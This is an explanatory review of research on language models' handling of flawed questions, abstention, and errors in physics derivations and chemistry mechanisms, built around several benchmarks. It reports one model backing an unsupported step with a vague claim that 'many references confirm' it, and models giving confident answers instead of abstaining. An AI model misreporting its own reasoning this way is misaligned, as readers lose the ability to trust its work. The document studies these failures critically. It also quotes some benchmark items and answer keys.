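Ahn and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap between knowing and acting, in which the models can recognise the faults but do not use that ability when asked for an answer. The evidence that the models can recognise the faults is weaker than it looks, because every test question is faulty and a model that always replied "yes" would score 100% in the last column. Without valid questions, the comparison cannot measure how often these models would have called a sound question faulty. Yang and Wang's experiment is stronger evidence of such a gap, though in different models, because the new form raised Opus 4.8's rejections from nine to 30 with only two false alarms on valid problems.

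Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of GPT-4 replies to see how the failures happen. In each pair, GPT-4 had flagged a question when asked about faults but answered it when not asked about them. In about 35% of the pairs, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In one question, several decks of cards contain 543 clubs in total, and Jake holds 561 of them and returns 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93, although Jake cannot hold more clubs than there are. In about 25% of the pairs, it answered a sound part of the question and ignored the rest. One question included the false claim that quenching a metal is the same as tempering it, then asked about the role of enthalpy in metallurgy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy without correcting the claim. In about 12% of the pairs, it gave a plausible general answer to a question that made little sense.

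These failures are not equally serious. The card count is meaningless, but the explanation of enthalpy does not depend on the false claim about quenching. When Ahn and colleagues tested their proposed fix, they also counted an answer as a failure if the model repaired the question and said so. One question asks how many swimming pools a giraffe could fill with the water it drinks in ten years. The model said that it was assuming a pool of 200,000 litres and answered about 0.91. Ahn and colleagues call this an unjustified assumption, but a teacher might well accept it as a good estimate. Li and colleagues count a reply as a success if it explains a contradiction and then works around it, so the two studies' failure rates are not comparable.

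### Training a model to decide before it answers

Ahn and colleagues propose DeIllusionLLM, a model trained to begin each reply with a marker that commits it to either diagnosing the question or answering it. For every training question, they collected one diagnosis and one answer from an existing model, put the matching marker in front of each, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B on both.

In ordinary training, the marker would be one token among perhaps hundreds and would have little influence. The researchers therefore gave it its own term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

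$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{marker}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_i .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{marker}}$ is the loss on the marker and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on token $i$ of the $N$ tokens that follow. The researchers also multiplied the loss for answers by 0.6, so diagnoses counted for more.

After training on its own outputs, Qwen identified 67.8% of the faults when simply asked to answer the questions, up from 10.8%. Its accuracy on the GPQA science questions barely changed, from 34.2% to 33.9%. A version trained on GPT-4's outputs identified 42.7% of the faults. The gain from self-training suggests that Qwen needed little new scientific knowledge to flag more of the flawed questions.

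It is less clear that the training taught the model when to diagnose. Every training question came from FaultyScience and appeared with both markers, so the markers did not indicate whether a question was sound. A model that ignored the question would learn from the training weights to assign the diagnosis marker a probability of $1/(1+0.6)$, or 62.5%. The version trained on GPT-4's outputs chose that marker on 54% of the FaultyScience test questions, 32% of a set of valid questions about causes, and 20% of GPQA. It did distinguish between the test sets, but it may have done so by their format, since about 90% of FaultyScience is open-ended and the two valid sets are multiple-choice.

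On GPQA, the model answered every question, even after choosing the diagnosis marker. On the valid questions about causes, it gave a diagnosis instead of an answer about 13% of the time. Ahn and colleagues do not report these figures for the self-trained version, which flagged far more faults and might also raise more false alarms. Testing that version on valid and flawed versions of the same open-ended questions would show whether it learned to check for faults or only to object more often.

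### Reasoning training and abstention

Training models to reason at length has made them much better at solving problems, but not necessarily at rejecting impossible ones. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that included more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. They made science questions from GPQA unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, which removed the facts needed to answer it, and kept the original versions for comparison.

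To isolate the effect of reasoning training, AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on: DeepSeek-R1-Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average after reasoning training, including in mathematics and science, which such training emphasises. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

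When the researchers examined the models' intermediate reasoning as well as their final answers, they found more expressions of uncertainty, but the models often left this doubt out and gave definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a prompt that described when to abstain improved the results of both reasoning and ordinary models.

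Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to label each reply as an abstention or not. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so the 24% figure is approximate. They also counted a reply with caveats as an abstention. Fable 5.1's reply about the beam failed Yang and Wang's test, but it might have counted as an abstention by this standard.

They suggest this happens because training with a reward for correct answers favours definite replies. Reasoning models can still reject flawed problems, however. In Yang and Wang's experiment in late 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and rejected all 30 flawed twins. The two studies use different kinds of flaw, though, since deleting the facts from a question leaves no contradiction that a calculation could reveal.

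Some recent models still fail to notice flaws outside science. *RPCBench* (2026) put flawed premises into requests for recommendations, and 11 models detected about 52% of them on average. When they detected a flaw, they could usually locate it and respond sensibly. By contrast, Opus 5 noticed every flaw in its first run on mechanics problems but did not always reject the flawed problem.

### The cost of false alarms

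A model that rejects more flawed problems may also solve fewer valid ones, so its value depends on how common flaws are. Let $f$ be the share of problems that are flawed. Suppose that a new answer form catches $g$ more flaws in every 30 flawed problems but loses $l$ correct answers in every 30 valid ones, and that a missed flaw costs $m$ times as much as a lost answer. The new form is worth using when $m\,g\,f$ exceeds $l\,(1-f)$, or

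$$f > \frac{l}{l+m\,g}.$$

With the "flawed" option, Opus 4.8 caught 21 more flaws and lost five correct answers. If missing a flaw and losing a correct answer are equally bad, the option helps only when more than 19% of problems are flawed. If missing a flaw is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to about 2%. Sonnet 5.5 caught three more flaws and lost four correct answers, so its thresholds are 57% and 12%. Opus 5 caught more flaws and lost no correct answers, so the option would help it whatever the share of flawed problems.

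An explicit warning likewise helped some models but not others. On nine of the pairs, Yang and Wang told the models to check for flaws and offered the "flawed" status. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each got seven more pairs fully right. GPT-5.5 had already rejected all nine flawed twins without a warning, so it could not improve on those. With the warning, it wrongly rejected two valid problems, and the number of pairs it got fully right fell from seven to four.

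False alarms matter most where flaws are rare. Opus 4.8 wrongly rejected two of 30 valid problems when it had the option to call a problem flawed. At that rate, if ten problems in 1,000 were flawed and it caught them all, it would also reject about 66 valid ones. A scientist who kept finding nothing wrong with rejected problems might soon ignore the warnings.

Most of the models made no false alarms on the 30 valid twins with the original form, but this result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 11%. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 5% rate would take several hundred valid problems per model, and Yang and Wang allowed up to 45 minutes for each reply.

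## Expert analysis of errors in physics derivations

Models usually write out a derivation when they solve a physics problem, so a reader can look for the wrong step. That step can be hard to find because the steps around it are often correct.

### How a derivation can look right and be invalid

A derivation is invalid if a step does not follow from the earlier ones or uses a formula where it does not hold. It can look plausible if every line resembles accepted physics. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, warn that language models may default to textbook approximations without checking that they apply. One of their examples is perturbation theory, which estimates the energies of a complicated quantum system by adding small corrections to those of a simple one. The corrections are reliable only if the disturbance to the simple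 system is small compared with the gaps between its energy levels.

Suppose a system has two levels with energies 0 and $\Delta$, and a disturbance of strength $w$ couples them. The lower energy is then

$$E_{\text{exact}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta - \sqrt{\Delta^2 + 4w^2}\right), \qquad E_{\text{textbook}} = -\frac{w^2}{\Delta}.$$

For $w = 0.1\Delta$, the textbook formula gives $-0.0100\Delta$ and the exact value is $-0.0099\Delta$. For $w = 3\Delta$, the formula gives $-9\Delta$ and the exact value is $-2.54\Delta$. The algebra is the same in both cases, so a reader who checks only the algebra will find nothing wrong. Taking the gap $\Delta$ to zero exposes the fault, because the textbook energy then falls without limit while the exact energy approaches $-w$.

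Lu and his co-authors also describe a model that puts the spins of a quantum system and those of its surroundings on the same lattice sites. The resulting equations may be solvable, but they no longer describe two separate systems. They also report that in early attempts to have models replicate research, the models carried out the standard procedures correctly but failed at the one nonstandard step. Because this is a position paper, these examples illustrate how derivations fail but not how often.

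### What the final answer hides

Most physics exams mark only the final answer, which can be right even when the derivation is wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues (*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, October 2026) looked for such cases by testing 39 models on QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. The problems range from hard graduate work to easier research problems.

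One problem asks for the central charge $c$ of a two-dimensional field theory, a number that depends on a parameter $\lambda$. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an expression that simplifies to

$$\frac{c}{2} = \lambda^2 + (\lambda-1)^2 - 2\lambda(\lambda-1) = 1,$$

which would make $c$ equal to 2 whatever the value of $\lambda$. It then referred to careful sign tracking "which many references confirm" and gave $c = -12\lambda^2 + 12\lambda - 2$. That answer is correct, but it does not follow from the line above it. The remark about references gives the reader an assurance where a derivation should be.

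Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge whether each derivation supported its answer. On average over the 39 models, 7.2% of correct answers had derivations that did not support them. The rate was roughly 20% to 40% for Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. However, three human experts agreed with Opus 5's verdicts on only 73% of a sample of 60 responses, so the true average could be well above or below 7.2%. The difference between the Llama models and the strongest ones is still probably too large to be explained by judging errors.

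Correct or mostly correct work can also be marked wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 found both lowest-energy states of a supersymmetric theory but got no credit because it did not put its answer in the required box. GPT-5.6 Terra made a more substantial mistake in a problem about the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles mass. It overlooked the normalisation of one field, so it obtained $4\lambda^2v^2$ for the square of the Higgs mass instead of $2\lambda^2v^2$. Its final coupling was too large by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Its method was otherwise sound, but an exam that marks only answers would give it zero, the same score as a model that used the wrong theory.

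### Classes of error

Researchers sort wrong answers by their main cause to distinguish such cases. The table compares the error classes in QFT-Bench with those in *PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks based on recent physics papers.

| Class | What goes wrong | Label in PRL-Bench | Label in QFT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual error | The model chooses the wrong theory, formula or boundary conditions | Formulaic or conceptual | Conceptual |
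| Derivation error | A step does not follow, or rests on an invented formula or unjustified assumption | Derivation | Mostly conceptual |
| Calculation error | The method is right, but a sign, factor or number is wrong | Calculation | Calculation |
| Textbook substitution | A familiar result or convention replaces the one that the problem asks for | No separate label | Strong-prior |

Both studies also have a label for answers that are missing, incomplete or not what was asked for. Because their labels differ, a 50% share of conceptual errors in one study does not mean the same as 50% in the other.

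The borders between classes of error are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues present an error by GPT-5.6 Luna as conceptual, but another reader might call it a slip in counting. The problem concerns Feynman diagrams, in which lines representing particles meet at points called vertices. Each of the $V$ vertices in the problem has one end of a vector-field line attached to it. An external line has one end at a vertex and an internal line has two, so $I$ internal lines and $E$ external lines must satisfy $2I + E = V$. Luna wrote $I + E = V$, which counts two lines when a single internal line joins two vertices.

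### PRL-Bench

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from 100 papers published in the leading physics journal *Physical Review Letters* between August 2025 and March 2026. They chose theoretical and computational work in five fields, from astrophysics to quantum information, and left out papers that depended on experiments, large datasets or heavy computing. Working with more than ten experts, they turned each paper into a research goal with several checkable subtasks, but did not specify which method to use. The models could run code but not search the web.

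GPT-5 marked the responses, giving points for final answers and for intermediate steps on a prepared list, so a partly sound derivation could earn some credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, 44.3 out of 100, and the other five models scored between 33.9 (Kimi K2.5) and 40.1 (Qwen 3.5 Plus). The models tested date from early 2026, and stronger ones were available in October.

Conceptual errors made up about 45% to 55% of failures for most of the models, calculation errors about 20% to 30%, and derivation errors about 8% to 13%. Derivation errors were more common in high-energy physics, where they accounted for 17% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23% of Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro's. By contrast, 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures were labelled incomplete. Zhang and colleagues report that it often restarted and corrected its derivations, adding unsupported assumptions to keep them consistent, and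 then failed to finish. The label also covers blank and partial answers, so some of these failures may not have been confident errors.

GPT-5 also assigned the error labels, one per subtask, and the paper reports no check of those labels by physicists. The sample task shows why a check would be useful. The model must calculate how the lowest energy of a simulated 5-by-5 lattice changes with a coupling, and the answer key gives 29.2609913710. A value like this depends on the numerical approximation as well as the physics, so if a model returns a somewhat different number, a grader can't tell from the number alone whether the model chose a wrong formula or ran a less accurate simulation.

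Errors are easier to diagnose in other parts of the same task. In one part, the model must give the total energy at three moments as the system evolves, and it earns a point for recognising that energy is conserved. If it reports three different energies, a reader can see the error without knowing the correct value. In another part, the model earns a point for noticing that the lattice's fourfold rotational symmetry makes two of the requested quantities equal.

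*CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models on 520 problems in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. The best model got under 30% right. GPT-4o sorted the errors into eight classes and attributed 66.5% of its own errors to misused physics concepts or models. But GPT-4o later got only 57% of the QFT-Bench problems right, so it is doubtful that it could reliably diagnose errors in graduate-level physics, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

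### Errors of stronger and weaker models in quantum field theory

Scores on QFT-Bench were much higher than on PRL-Bench. Twelve of the 39 models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75 problems. The tasks are very different, since each QFT-Bench problem has one well-defined target and a closed-form answer. Liu and colleagues also tried the problems on Sonnet 5 in advance and fixed the missing assumptions and ambiguous conventions they found.

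A computer algebra program compared the answers with the key, and Opus 5 judged those the program could not match. The program matched 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, which left about a third for Opus 5 to judge. Experts agreed with Opus 5's judgments of answers on 98% of the 60 sampled responses, so the accuracy figures are much more trustworthy than the verdicts on derivations.

The table compares errors in the higher-scoring half of the models with those in the rest. Liu and colleagues report the share of wrong answers with each type of error. The last two columns give the estimated number of each type per 100 problems, calculated from those shares and the models' accuracy.

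| Class | Share of wrong answers, higher half | Share of wrong answers, others | Errors per 100 problems, higher half | Errors per 100 problems, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 47.2% | about 1 | about 15 |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% | about 1 | about 6 |
| Textbook substitution | 23.4% | 13.4% | about 1 | about 4 |
| Instruction following | 31.5% | 20.8% | about 1.5 | about 7 |

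Conceptual errors are the largest class for the weaker models and are uncommon in the stronger ones. The stronger models also make fewer textbook substitutions, about one per 100 problems instead of four, but these substitutions are a larger share of their errors because conceptual errors fall by an even larger proportion.

These shares are a poor guide to the best models, because the nine with the highest scores gave only 11 wrong answers between them in 675 attempts, too few to divide into four classes. Opus 5 assigned the labels, and the experts did not check them. The shares varied by only about two points when it repeated the classification three times, but a model can make the same misjudgement each time. Nearly a third of the stronger models' errors were failures to follow instructions, and some of these failures, like Sonnet 5's missing box, have nothing to do with physics.

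### A textbook substitution, line by line

Kimi K3's answer to one QFT-Bench problem contains a correct derivation followed by a wrong result. The problem concerns an SU(2) gauge theory, a relative of electromagnetism with three electric and three magnetic fields, labelled $a = 1, 2, 3$. Its Lagrangian, the expression from which the equations of motion follow, begins

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{4}F_a^{\mu\nu}F^a_{\mu\nu} - \frac{\theta e^2}{32\pi^2}F_a^{\mu\nu}\tilde F^a_{\mu\nu} + \cdots$$

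Here $F$ contains the electric and magnetic fields, $e$ is the coupling strength and $\theta$ is a constant. The first term is the counterpart of ordinary electromagnetism, and the second multiplies electric fields by magnetic ones. The theory also has a field $\phi^a$, whose typical size is $v$. The problem specifies a symmetry that changes the gauge field $A$ by

$$\delta A^a_\mu = \frac{1}{ev}D_\mu\phi^a,$$

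where $D_\mu$ is a form of derivative suited to the theory. It asks for the Noether charge $\mathcal{Q}$, the conserved quantity that belongs to this symmetry, in terms of

$$Q = \frac{1}{v}\int d^3x\,E^a_i D_i\phi^a, \qquad g = \frac{1}{v}\int d^3x\,B^a_i D_i\phi^a.$$

The first step is to find the momentum $\Pi$ that corresponds to the gauge field, by differentiating the Lagrangian with respect to the field's rate of change. With the problem's sign conventions, the two terms give

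$$\Pi^a_i = E^a_i + \frac{\theta e^2}{8\pi^2}B^a_i.$$

Next, multiply the momentum by the change in the field and integrate over space:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \int d^3x\,\Pi^a_i\,\delta A^a_i = \frac{1}{ev}\int d^3x\left(E^a_i + \frac{\theta e^2}{8\pi^2}B^a_i\right)D_i\phi^a.$$

Substituting the definitions of $Q$ and $g$ gives the reference answer,

$$\mathcal{Q} = \frac{Q}{e} + \frac{\theta e}{8\pi^2}\,g.$$

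Kimi K3 got this far. It then multiplied the result by $e$, so that the first term would be the electric charge in its usual form, and gave as its final answer

$$\mathcal{Q} = Q + \frac{\theta e^2}{8\pi^2}\,g.$$

The last step fails because the factor $1/e$ in $\delta A$ already fixes the size of the charge. Kimi K3's answer is correct for a different transformation, $\delta A^a_\mu = D_\mu\phi^a/v$. If $e$ were 0.3, its answer would be 0.3 times the correct one.

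Lu and colleagues propose that models check their results for consistent units, sensible special cases and respect for symmetries. Checking units does not help here because $e$ is a pure number in the units particle physicists normally use, so multiplying by it leaves the units unchanged.

A limiting case exposes the error. When $\theta = 0$, the momentum is just the electric field, and the transformation specified in the problem gives $\mathcal{Q} = \int d^3x\,E^a_i\,\delta A^a_i = Q/e$. Kimi K3's formula gives $Q$ instead. The check works only if the solver uses that transformation. A solver who only compared the result with the familiar electric charge would see a match and accept the wrong answer.

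The symmetry itself provides another check. A Noether charge must generate its own transformation, which in classical mechanics means that the Poisson bracket of the field with the charge equals the change in the field:

$$\{A^a_i, \mathcal{Q}\} = \delta A^a_i.$$

The reference answer satisfies this equation, while Kimi K3's produces a change $e$ times too large.

Kimi K3 wrote down the correct result and disclosed the rescaling, so a physicist who reads the whole reply can recover the right formula, but someone who copies only the boxed answer gets a wrong one with no warning. Liu and colleagues mention similar cases in which a model reversed a correctly derived sign, or used a well-known definition of a quantity instead of the one given in the problem.

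### Questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept missing

Ansari and colleagues, the Yale-led team that audited six physics exams, looked for questions that were still difficult after their corrections. On 45 of the 462 questions they kept or repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at most one accepted answer in four attempts. Nineteen of the 45 came from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and three to six came from each of the other five exams.

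Chance does not explain most of these misses. The model averaged about 88% accuracy over the six corrected exams, so if its errors had been random, only about three questions would have had three or more misses.

In some cases the model did the physics correctly but answered a related question instead of the one asked. One HLE problem asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of certain Feynman diagrams. All four attempts found the right factors (48, 16 and 128), which sum to 192, but then added their reciprocals, which gives about 0.09. In a problem about sodium light passing through two slits, every attempt used a wavelength that the question explicitly excluded.

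Other answers were valid in only some of the cases the question allowed. In all four attempts at a problem from CMT-Benchmark, the model accepted the claim that a system of electrons is superconducting. The question allowed the rate at which electrons hop between sites to be zero, and electrons that cannot move cannot carry a current. Checking this standard limiting case would have shown that the claim was false. In a problem from CritPt, the model left out the complex phases of certain parameters, which can change the sign of the predicted coupling. In one attempt, the model explicitly assumed that the parameters were real.

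The model also used correct results where they did not apply. When a projectile explodes in flight, the centre of mass of its fragments continues along the original path. All four attempts used this fact to relate the fragments' landing points. But fragments can land at different times, and once one has hit the ground, the centre of mass no longer has to follow that path. On another HLE problem, three attempts took a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity.

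These errors resemble those of the stronger models on QFT-Bench. Kimi K3's rescaled charge and the borrowed minus sign both replace what the problem requires with something familiar, and summing reciprocals would count as an instruction-following error under Liu and colleagues' labels. In both studies, strong models often apply the necessary physics but not the problem's exact conditions. How often this happens is less clear, because Ansari and colleagues give examples of the three patterns but do not count how many of the 45 questions fit each one. They did this analysis themselves, after a language model had judged which answers to accept.

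Some of the 45 questions may also still be faulty. On HLE physics, reviewers had examined only 12 of the 116 questions that remained in the corrected exam, so at least seven of the 19 persistent misses there had never been reviewed. By the same reasoning, at least two of the persistent misses on UGPhysics had never been reviewed either.

Problems without a known answer remain much harder. Ansari and colleagues tested GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents did not fully solve any of the physics problems.

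None of these physics studies recorded stated confidence or reported how many wrong derivations contained a hedge, so the number of confident errors is unknown. The repeated errors do show a risk in a common substitute for stated confidence, which is asking a model the same question several times and trusting an answer that recurs. GPT-5.6 Sol added the reciprocals of the symmetry factors in all four attempts, so its wrong answer would have looked certain by that method.

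## Step-by-step tests of chemical reaction mechanisms

Like a physics derivation, a reaction mechanism is a series of steps that a reader can check. Each step produces specific molecules, so a reader can catch some errors by counting atoms. A step can also be wrong even when its atoms balance, because the reaction it describes does not happen.

### What every step must satisfy

Chemists draw a mechanism as a chain of intermediates, the short-lived molecules between reactants and products, with curved arrows showing where pairs of electrons move. Each step must conserve the number of atoms of each element and the total charge. Every atom must also have an allowed valence, or number of bonds. A carbon atom with five bonds is almost always a mistake. The electron movements must also be plausible, so each arrow has to start at a bond or a lone pair of electrons and end at an atom that can accept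 the electrons.

For example, borohydride ($\text{BH}_4^-$) reduces an aldehyde by passing a hydrogen atom to the carbon of its C=O group, together with both electrons of the B–H bond. One of the two bonds between carbon and oxygen then becomes a lone pair on the oxygen. The formal charge of an atom is

$$q = v - l - b,$$

where $v$ is the number of outer electrons in the neutral atom, $l$ the number of electrons in its lone pairs and $b$ its number of bonds. Boron goes from $3-0-4=-1$ to $3-0-3=0$, and oxygen goes from $6-4-2=0$ to $6-6-1=-1$. The total stays at −1, and the carbon has four bonds before and after.

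A model can reach the correct product through steps that break these rules. It may remember which product a familiar reaction gives and then make up intermediates to connect the reactants to that product. Some tests supply the product, so reaching it is not evidence that the steps are valid.

### oMeBench

Xu and Zhang (2025), in *oMeBench*, tested models on 196 organic reactions with 858 steps. Each model received the reactants, products and conditions. For every step, it had to write the intermediate in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, and choose the step type from 30 options. The full collection has more than 10,000 annotated steps, but most are training data that Gemini 2.5 Pro generated by swapping side groups in mechanism templates.

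A program aligns the model's steps with the reference mechanism and calculates

$$S = \sum_k w_k\,[\hat t_k = t_k]\,[\hat I_k = I_k].$$

Here $t_k$ is the type of step $k$, $I_k$ is its intermediate, and hats mark the model's versions. Each bracket is 1 if the model's version matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and are larger for harder steps. A second score gives partial credit for similar intermediates.

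This score gives partial credit for incomplete mechanisms, so it differs from the share of mechanisms that a model gets right. In the reference mechanism for the Nazarov reaction, the step that closes the five-membered ring has a weight of 57%. A model that got only the other three steps right would score 43% without explaining how the ring forms.

The table shows the scores with exact matching. "Readable structures" is the share of intermediates that a chemistry program could interpret as molecules.

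| Model | Readable structures | Step types right | Score, all reactions | Score, easy | Score, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 20.3% | 3.9% | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 51.9% | 23.6% | 42.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 57.8% | 34.9% | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2% | 53.1% | 29.1% | 37.7% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 66.6% | 42.6% | 59.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.2% | 63.5% | 47.6% | 71.5% | 32.6% |

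The best of these models now produce almost no unreadable structures, but they still lose more than half of the credit. Most of their remaining errors are therefore possible molecules in the wrong place, which are harder for a reader to spot than malformed structures.

Scores rose sharply, to 69.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 65.0% for GPT-5.5, when the prompt included three worked mechanisms for similar reactions. Randomly chosen examples helped much less in tests on older models. The similar examples came from the training data, whose templates cover many of the same reactions, so they often showed the required route with different side groups.

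### FukuyamaBench

*Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (Dang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FukuyamaBench, which scores models on whole mechanisms. Its 319 problems come from a Japanese workbook. Set A has 78 fundamental problems, Set B has 131 at about graduate level, and Set C has 110 from research laboratories. To pass a problem, a model must match every intermediate where the molecule's skeleton or functional groups change. These intermediates are called checkpoints, and minor proton transfers don't count as checkpoints.

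Gemini 3 Pro's best-known result, 22.3%, applies only to Set A. It is the model's single-attempt success rate at predicting all the intermediates and the product from the starting materials and conditions. The table compares this task with two easier ones.

| Gemini 3 Pro's task | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step, starting from a correct intermediate | 49.8% | 42.9% | 32.7% |
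| All intermediates, with the product given | 44.9% | 20.6% | 4.5% |
| All intermediates and the product | 22.3% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Across all 319 problems, the success rate is about 9% without the product and 21% with it. On Set A, knowing the product doubles the success rate, but more than half of the routes are still wrong.

Errors at individual steps are enough to explain the low scores on whole mechanisms. Set A has about 3.2 checkpoints per problem, Set B 3.5 and Set C 4.5. If each checkpoint were an independent trial with the success rate in the table's first row, Gemini would complete about 11% of the mechanisms in Set A, 5% in Set B and 0.7% in Set C. It did somewhat better, probably because its correct steps are concentrated in the easier problems. The calculation is rough because the first row also counts minor proton transfers.

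Gemini 3 Pro also helped transcribe the reference mechanisms from the workbook's drawings. It transcribed 173 of the 319 correctly, and chemists corrected the rest. This may have made the reference format slightly more familiar to Gemini than to other models.

### Named reactions that do not fit the molecule

Chemists group reactions into named types, each with a standard mechanism. In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 13 science olympiad exams and found that models often recall a plausible named mechanism but fail to adapt it to the molecule in the question.

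One question from the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad was about an Evans aldol reaction. This reaction joins two molecules and can create two new stereocentres, carbon atoms whose attached groups can have either of two arrangements in space. A temporary group called a chiral auxiliary controls which of the four combinations of arrangements forms. The question asked for the positions of the groups in a six-membered transition state (the brief arrangement of atoms in the middle of the step) and then for the product.

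Gemini 3.5 Flash fluently explained an aldol reaction, but it treated the starting material as generic and put groups in the wrong positions. It scored 0 out of 15 for the transition state and 0 out of 4 for the product. The general aldol mechanism was relevant, but the answer depended on this molecule's auxiliary.

Dang and colleagues report a more basic mismatch, in which Qwen3-30B described ordinary amide hydrolysis for a problem based on the Hofmann rearrangement. The rearrangement turns an amide into an amine with one carbon fewer, while hydrolysis keeps that carbon in a carboxylic acid.

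On the chemistry exams in Zhao and colleagues' study, models earned 34.7% of the points for stereochemistry (the arrangement of groups in space) and 78.4% for physical chemistry. The stereochemistry figure comes from 187 graded answers, or only about 13 questions if all 14 models answered each one. Models may also have lost some points because of the format. On most exams they received text descriptions instead of images, and they had to describe structures in words precisely enough for a grader to reconstruct them.

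A mechanism in Xu and Zhang's case studies shows how a model can lose track of the molecule. The reaction joins an amino ketone to ethyl acetoacetate and gives a pyrrole, a five-membered ring with one nitrogen atom. The reactants together have the formula C₁₄H₁₉NO₄ and the product is C₁₄H₁₅NO₂, so the reaction must release two molecules of water. The table lists the model's six steps, with formulas calculated from its structures.

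| Step | What the model did | Formula after the step | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joined the two molecules through a new carbon–carbon bond | C₁₄H₁₉NO₄ | All atoms present |
| 2 | Removed water | C₁₄H₁₇NO₃ | Correct loss of H₂O |
| 3 | Closed a five-membered ring through nitrogen | C₁₄H₁₇NO₃ | All atoms present |
| 4 | Called the step an elimination and drew a six-membered ring | C₁₅H₁₅NO₂ | One carbon from nowhere |
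| 5 | Called the step a proton transfer and moved the phenyl group | C₁₅H₁₇NO₂ | Two extra hydrogens, impossible rearrangement |
| 6 | Called the step an elimination and drew another six-membered ring | C₁₅H₁₅NO₂ | Not the requested product |

After step 3, the model only needed to remove another molecule of water and move a proton to reach the pyrrole. Instead, in step 4 it drew a pyridine, a six-membered ring with one nitrogen atom. This structure has allowed valences and would pass a check for chemical validity, but the reactants don't contain enough carbon to make it. In step 5 the model drew a dihydropyridine. The Hantzsch synthesis makes rings of this kind and also uses ethyl acetoacetate, so the model may have switched from one named reaction to another.

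The expert comments on this case are unreliable. They describe step 1 as unconnected to the product, but the carbon–carbon bond it forms is present in the pyrrole. They also describe the last structure as the correct product, but it has the wrong ring size and an extra carbon. The usual mechanism starts with the amine attacking the ketone of ethyl acetoacetate. That is probably the better first step, but the order of the model's first three steps is also possible.

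### What a rule-based checker can catch

A program could have stopped this mechanism at step 4. Neukomm, Jončev and Schwaller (2025), in *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES*, describe a system in which a model writes only the starting molecules and the electron movements, and a program works out the resulting molecules. MechSMILES, the text format for these instructions, allows three moves:

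- A lone pair on one atom forms a bond to another atom.
- A bond breaks, and both electrons go to one of its atoms.
- The electrons of a bond form a new bond to a third atom.

The borohydride reduction uses the third move to transfer hydrogen from boron to carbon, and the second to turn a carbon–oxygen bond into a lone pair. None of the moves can create an atom or change the total charge, so no sequence of them could have added the extra carbon to the pyrrole.

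The program still permits many reactions that wouldn't happen. In one of Neukomm and colleagues' examples, borohydride reacts with a molecule that contains both an aldehyde and a ketone. The rules allow more than 1,000 first moves, few of which make chemical sense. For example, they allow hydrogen to go to the ketone instead of the aldehyde. This step conserves atoms and charge and is a normal reaction of ketones, but borohydride usually reacts faster with aldehydes. The program would need information about reaction rates to identify the step as unlikely here.

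Checking conservation rules also won't reveal the error in the Evans aldol answer if only the arrangement of the bonds in space is wrong, because both versions contain the same atoms and bonds. Nor does following the rules guarantee a correct mechanism. FlowER, a specialised model that predicts reactions by redistributing electrons, recovered 89% of the mechanisms in its own test set but only 5.1% in FukuyamaBench's Set A.

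Neukomm and colleagues also trained small language models to search for a permitted route between given reactants and a given product. In one planned synthesis, the search found no mechanism for the last step. The researchers traced the failure to a badly formed chemical name in a patent, which had probably led software to draw the wrong molecule. With the structure corrected, the search found a simple route.

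A failed search doesn't prove that a reaction is impossible. Before extra training, one of these models found the mechanism for none of five ozonolysis reactions and one of eight Suzuki couplings, although both types are well established. After training on 40 more examples of each type, it found three of five and four of eight. The system also leaves out radical reactions, in which electrons move one at a time.

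### Reasonable mechanisms that fail an exact match

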